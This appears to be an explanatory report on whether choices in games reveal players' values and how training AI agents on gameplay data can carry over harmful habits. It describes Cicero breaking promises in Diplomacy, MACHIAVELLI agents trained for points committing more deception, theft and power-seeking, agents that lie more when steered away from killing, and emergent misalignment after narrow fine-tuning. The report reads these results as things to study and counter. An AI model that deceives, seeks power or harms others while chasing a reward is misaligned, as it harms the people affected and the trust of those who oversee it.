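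*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in each message, such as sharing a plan for a move. It then compares how people and models use these tactics and examines which ones are associated with success. The old human games are useful here for comparison, even with agents that never trained on them.

The honesty of these general models is harder to check in one respect. Cicero's developers could look up the plan that produced a message, and Wongkamjan and colleagues used those plans to measure persuasion. A language model that writes both its messages and its orders may have no separate plan to inspect. Researchers can ask it to state its intentions before it negotiates, as they asked the human players, but then they have to trust the answer.

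## Whether choices in games show people's values

Diplomacy rewards well-timed lies, so its records contain lies by people who may be honest elsewhere. Players on the PLAICraft server occasionally steal from each other, and the recordings can't show whether the same people would steal outside Minecraft. A developer who trains an agent on such play needs to know how much the choices reflect the players' own values rather than the game.

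Some researchers think behaviour in games is good evidence about people. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, cite Edward Castronova's argument that online games can serve as living laboratories for social science, and Dmitri Williams's "mapping principle", by which behaviour in a game corresponds to behaviour outside it. Games record what people do instead of what they say they would do, and can include far more people than a laboratory could test. Players also put months of effort into characters and property they can lose. *Design Bioethics*, which argues for using games in ethics research, cites several studies in which most players reported deciding much as they would in real life.

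The opposing view is that a game's rules, its fiction and the lack of real consequences change what a choice means. A player who robs a shopkeeper in a game has hurt nobody, and the game may have offered no other way to get a sword. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. In the role-playing game Fallout 3, a player's Karma score affects how friendly and helpful other characters are. The Conversation's *Videogames and morality* points out that a player may therefore be kind for selfish reasons, or because they have decided to play a virtuous character.

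### Attitude and incentive

A simple model shows why both sides can look at the same records and disagree. Suppose the chance that a player steals is

P(steal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + g)))

where v is the player's own attitude to stealing and g is the incentive the game provides. Negative numbers make theft less likely. Three very different players could then produce identical records:

| Attitude (v) | Game's incentive (g) | Steals in this game | Would steal with no incentive (g = 0) |
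|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| −5 | 6 | 73% | 0.7% |

The records show only the sum, which is 1 in every row. More hours of play would make the estimate of the sum more exact but would not separate its parts. An agent cloned from any of these players will steal 73% of the time, even where the incentive is absent.

Comparing players is more informative. If two people face the same incentive and one steals 73% of the time and the other 27%, their sums of incentive and attitude are 1 and −1, so their attitudes differ by 2. A game might therefore rank people correctly by honesty even if it makes all of them seem less honest than they are.

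Researchers have two main ways to separate the effect of people's values on their choices from the effect of the game's incentives. They can measure people's attitudes outside the game, or they can change the incentives and see whether people choose differently.

### Moral choices in story games

In *Mirrored morality*, Weaver and Lewis (2012) gave 75 people a questionnaire about their moral concerns, such as harm and fairness, and then recorded them playing the first act of Fallout 3. Most players made moral choices and treated the characters much as they would treat people. Their questionnaire answers also predicted differences in their choices. Players who behaved antisocially felt more guilt but enjoyed the game just as much.

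Everyone played the same part of the same game, so comparing their choices can reveal differences in attitude. The comparison is weaker evidence of how often these players would steal or kill elsewhere. The volunteers were all aged 18 to 24, according to Medical News Today.

A later study, *It's Double Edged*, found a weaker link among participants from an online forum about Mass Effect, a science-fiction game series. Three of the questionnaire's moral concerns correlated with participants' choices in the games, but only concern about harm and care predicted those choices.

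Detroit: Become Human, a story game about androids, provides evidence from many more players because it publishes how many people chose each option. *Moral Minds in Gaming* used these statistics and classed 73% of the game's decisions as morally relevant. Players tended to behave well, and did so more often when they had little time to decide. The game sets time limits on only some decisions, and these may differ from the rest in other ways, so *Kill or Spare* tested time pressure in an experiment. Its 101 participants played four chapters with or without time pressure, and those under pressure made a larger share of moral choices. This may be because they had less time to work out what the game rewards.

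Players' choices seem to become a weaker guide to their values as they gain experience with a game. For *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (2014), Lange surveyed more than 1,000 players and found that they usually preferred to be good, but were more likely to choose evil when they played a game a second time. Their values probably hadn't changed, but they had already seen the good story and wanted to see the other one. Weaver similarly suggested in Popular Science's *Want to Dominate The Game?* (2012) that players' morality is hard to override at first but may give way as they spend more time in a game.

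Developers often record experienced players for training data. Many of NitroGen's videos come from speedrunners, who may have finished the same game hundreds of times. Their choices show how to play quickly, but are poor evidence of how the players feel about the characters.

### Changing the incentive

Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023) at Macquarie University in Australia built their own game, *The Great Fire*, so that they could change the incentive directly. The player controls a cinema usher in the 1940s and makes eight main decisions, including whether to rob a sleeping man, kick a dog, or sacrifice one child to save three. An optional meter scores each choice as good or evil. The researchers compared players who saw no meter with players whose meter matched or contradicted ordinary moral intuition.

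Without a morality meter, players tended to avoid stealing and needless harm. A meter that rated theft as good made little difference. Ryan told Thwaites (2023), in *Good vs evil*, that about 10% of players stole regardless. When the right choice was debatable, players followed the meter if it had matched their intuitions earlier. They also followed the majority if the game showed them what other players had chosen.

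Kotaku Australia reports that the meter could change decisions by as much as 20% in dilemmas like the one about the children. If that means a rise from 50% to 70%, the meter's effect was 0.85 in the model above. The same effect would raise stealing from 10% to 21%, but the experiment found no such rise. The meter must have had less influence where players were already sure of their own view, so v and g don't simply add up. A change of incentive may therefore affect clear moral choices less than the model predicts, which is mildly good news for developers.

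The experiment also casts some doubt on what players say about themselves. Some reported that they had ignored the meter, yet changes to it still affected their behaviour. But the only reward The Great Fire's meter offered was approval, so a game that gave players a much better weapon for robbing someone would be a harder test of players' values.

### The end of the ArcheAge beta test

Kang and colleagues studied a natural experiment in which players' actions stopped having lasting consequences in the game. ArcheAge is an online fantasy game in which players fight, farm, trade and build houses. Its Korean developer, XLGames, ran a closed beta test with a limited group of players for about 11 weeks, until February 20, 2012, and then deleted every character. The researchers obtained anonymised logs with 275 million records from 81,174 players.

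The game treats killing a player of one's own race as murder and penalises it. Murders' share of all fights between players was high at the start, then fell, and rose again in the last third of the test. But only 334 players committed a murder in the final two weeks, which is 0.4% of everyone who took part, though it would be a larger share of those still playing.

To see whether the approaching end had caused this, Kang and colleagues compared people who stayed until the deletion with people who had quit earlier. They looked for actions that players performed far more often on their last day than usual. Killing other players ranked sixth among such actions for the early quitters, but only 48th for those who stayed. Neither group had much reason to fear a penalty. Those who stayed spent their last day sending messages and forming parties, and the mood of public chat remained slightly positive.

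Removing the penalty was therefore not enough to make most players violent. The early quitters may have been more aggressive because they had lost interest in the game and its community, but players chose when to leave, so the comparison can't prove this.

Players in both groups largely stopped completing quests and strengthening their characters. Kang and colleagues infer that people usually do these things for the future benefits, not for enjoyment. An agent trained to imitate the players' behaviour in the earlier weeks would look hard-working, but the players worked mostly for a future reward and stopped when it was gone.

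Kang and colleagues warn against treating the end of a game as equivalent to a real apocalypse. No one died, and some players had probably seen earlier tests end the same way.

### Virtual economies and wars

Other researchers have compared whole virtual societies with real ones. Williams, Castronova and colleagues analysed 314 million transactions in the fantasy game EverQuest II, according to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?* IEEE Spectrum's *Virtual Economies and the Real Things* reports that prices on one server rose more than 50% in five months as new players arrived and spent money. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* found that wealth in the online space game Pardus has a distribution shaped like that of real economies, though slightly more equal than in many Western countries.

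These results support using games to study markets. They are much weaker evidence about values, because both honest and dishonest traders will pay more for a shield when money is plentiful.

*On the connection between real-world circumstances and online player behaviour* (Belaza, Ryckebusch and colleagues, 2020) compared the behaviour of players of the space game EVE Online with levels of violence in their home countries. Players from more violent countries were less likely to attack other players but destroyed more computer-controlled ships, though the second relationship was statistically clear only in the study's fullest models. Whether players from more violent countries appear more aggressive would thus depend on whether a developer counted attacks on players or on computer-controlled ships.

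Belaza and colleagues suggest that fighting other players may be a social activity or a safe outlet for aggression, but they didn't test either explanation. Their models accounted for 11% to 23% of the variation between countries, and country averages can't show how any individual behaves.

The links between trading and players' home economies were weaker still, accounting for 2% to 4% of the variation. But players' real finances can affect their incentives. EVE players can pay for their subscription with money earned in the game, so someone short of real money has a stronger reason to trade carefully. If players of the same game have different incentives, even comparing their choices won't clearly reveal their attitudes.

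### MACHIAVELLI and later tests

An agent trained only to score points has no attitude to counter the game's incentive. Alexander Pan and colleagues tested such agents in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the agent reads a passage and chooses what to do next.

*Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* reports that a language model labelled the scenes and that its labels correlated well with those written by people. The labels cover 13 kinds of violation, such as deception, theft and killing, as well as harm to other characters' well-being and gains in power. Researchers can add up the harm an agent does over a game and compare it with the points it earns.

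Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games, with a small language model, LLaMA 2, in place of the GPT-4 used originally. Violations and power are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100:

| Agent | Share of available points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
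| Trained for points with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |

Training the agent for points more than doubled its score but raised its violations by 62%. An artificial conscience, a classifier that lowers an action's estimated value during training if the action looks harmful, removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations and lowered the score by only 7%. Most of the extra harm was therefore unnecessary for a high score, and the agent caused it because nothing in its training discouraged it.

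Two newer general-purpose models did not show the earlier agents' large rise in harm. In a June 2026 run published in Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 34% more achievements than a random agent and committed 8% fewer violations. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 14% fewer achievements and committed 5% fewer violations. Both models' violation counts are too close to the random agent's to show strong moral restraint.

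The test's limits could explain this. Each model played each game only once and saw only the current scene, so it couldn't remember a promise or carry out a long plan. The models also had instructions to pursue achievements in what was plainly a story, so a model's decision to rob a fictional character is as ambiguous as a person's.

Later tests set reward against ethics more explicitly. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put language models in repeated games where cooperating was the moral choice but reduced their reward. The models often failed to cooperate even when the moral context was clear, and their behaviour varied with the type of game and how the researchers described it. In *Survival Games* (2025), where models controlled a robot in a simulation with scarce food, a few models committed most of the ethical violations while others committed none. Incentives therefore matter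 for these models too, but models respond to them differently.

### Which uses are exposed

The problem is smallest where a developer wants an agent to learn only a skill from game data. Navigation is the clearest case, because a good route is much the same thing in a game and on a street. *Wayfinding and path integration deficits detected using a virtual reality mobile app* notes that in the Sea Hero Quest experiment, performance in the game had a correlation of 0.44 with performance on city streets. Game performance therefore accounts for only about 19% of the variation between people in street performance.

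How people drive in a game depends on both their skills and their aims. Players of Grand Theft Auto learn how a car behaves when it brakes, and an agent could use this knowledge in other settings. But how late they brake also depends on what they lose in a crash, which is usually a few seconds. An agent trained to imitate them would learn this willingness to take risks along with the skill.

Teamwork in a game is weak evidence of how people act when helping others requires sacrifice. A player who heals a teammate in a competitive match also improves their own chance of winning, and may not help a stranger who can do nothing for them. Negotiation is the weakest evidence of people's values, because almost every message serves an aim shaped by the game's rules. For example, Cicero, an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, made promises to its allies and later broke some of them.

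Recent experiments show that skills learned from games carry over to robots. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 259 hours of human demonstrations and more than 1,000 hours of gameplay with inferred actions. The model then succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and 83.3% on a navigation benchmark.

Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*. They trained a robot model on 223 hours of those human recordings, from 20 games, before teaching it the LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 1,811 of 2,000 attempts, compared with 1,718 for the same model without the games. The effect varied greatly between tasks. With the games, the model placed two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but put soup and tomato sauce in a basket in only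 24, down from 42. It also had more training overall, so the gain may not all come from the games.

In *From Gameplay to Policy* (2026), ten hours of play in a purpose-built kitchen game improved a real robot's success at picking up objects, pouring and using tools when it had few robot demonstrations to learn from.

These studies measured whether the robot completed its task. None reports whether habits such as aggression or risk-taking carried over, and a robot arm moving a mug has little opportunity to show them. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same game, one on data from players rewarded for theft and the other on data from players penalised for it. Both copies would then be given a task outside the game in which they could take something that wasn't theirs.

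Some evidence from text suggests that aims can spread in this way. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They found it even in models trained to express unpopular tastes in art and music, though none of their training data came from games. The risk is probably greater for agents like SIMA 2, which began as a language model, than for a policy like NitroGen's, which only turns images into controller movements.

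### Filtering, instructions, feedback and retraining

The most obvious remedy, deleting the unwanted behaviour from the recordings, can leave too much of it behind. Suppose a player steals on 73 of 100 occasions and a filter catches 90% of the thefts, about the share of labelled violations that Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers caught in text. About 7 thefts remain alongside 27 honest choices, so the cloned agent still steals 21% of the time, more than the 12% expected from the player's own attitude.

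A perfect filter would eliminate theft in the recorded situations by applying the developer's values, without discovering the player's. This may be what the developer wants. Someone must still decide what counts as theft in each game, and a filter that removes whole scenes also removes examples of how victims and bystanders respond.

One way to keep the recordings is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

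For gameplay, the instruction might say that the game rewards theft and that nobody is really hurt. This would in effect tell the model about g. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, uses k to measure how much of the training carries over when the instruction is removed; k is 1 if the change is just as strong without it. Suppose a model would steal 5% of the time by default and 60% with the instruction, and the recordings show theft 73% of the time. Training needs to add 13 percentage points with the instruction, compared with 68 without it. If k is 0.5, 6.5 of those 13 points remain after the instruction is removed.

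These figures are invented. Tan and colleagues didn't test the method on gameplay, and it can't work on a policy that takes no text. They found that some prompts could still bring out the bad behaviour after inoculation, so an agent that had learned to steal "in a game" might steal again if a user described a real task as a game.

Separate feedback, like that of BASALT's judges, can directly supply the attitudes that gameplay data lacks, if people judge the agent by the standards of the place where it will work. The artificial conscience shows how well this can work when the labels are good. But The Great Fire's players followed the crowd when they were unsure, so judges should decide without seeing each other's answers. They also need to know what would happen outside the game, since a shove that takes one health point from a player could injure a care-home resident.

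Feedback can also guide an agent after training. Mujtaba and colleagues combined the choices of the agent trained for points with those of a classifier for one kind of harm at a time. When the two had equal weight, violations fell from 162 to about 100 on average, but the agent lost nearly half its points. Reducing one harm could also increase another. Agents that were steered away from killing sometimes deceived people more, because lying was the alternative to violence in many scenes.

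Retraining on demonstrations from the new setting is the most thorough remedy, and also the most expensive. After training on games, Zhou and colleagues' robot model learned each group of tasks from robot demonstrations. The effects of such retraining may not last. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents trained with the artificial conscience in the opposite direction, their violations for killing and deception came close to those of the agent trained only for points. A robot retrained on recordings of care-home staff could also revert to behaviour learned from games in situations that the recordings don't cover.
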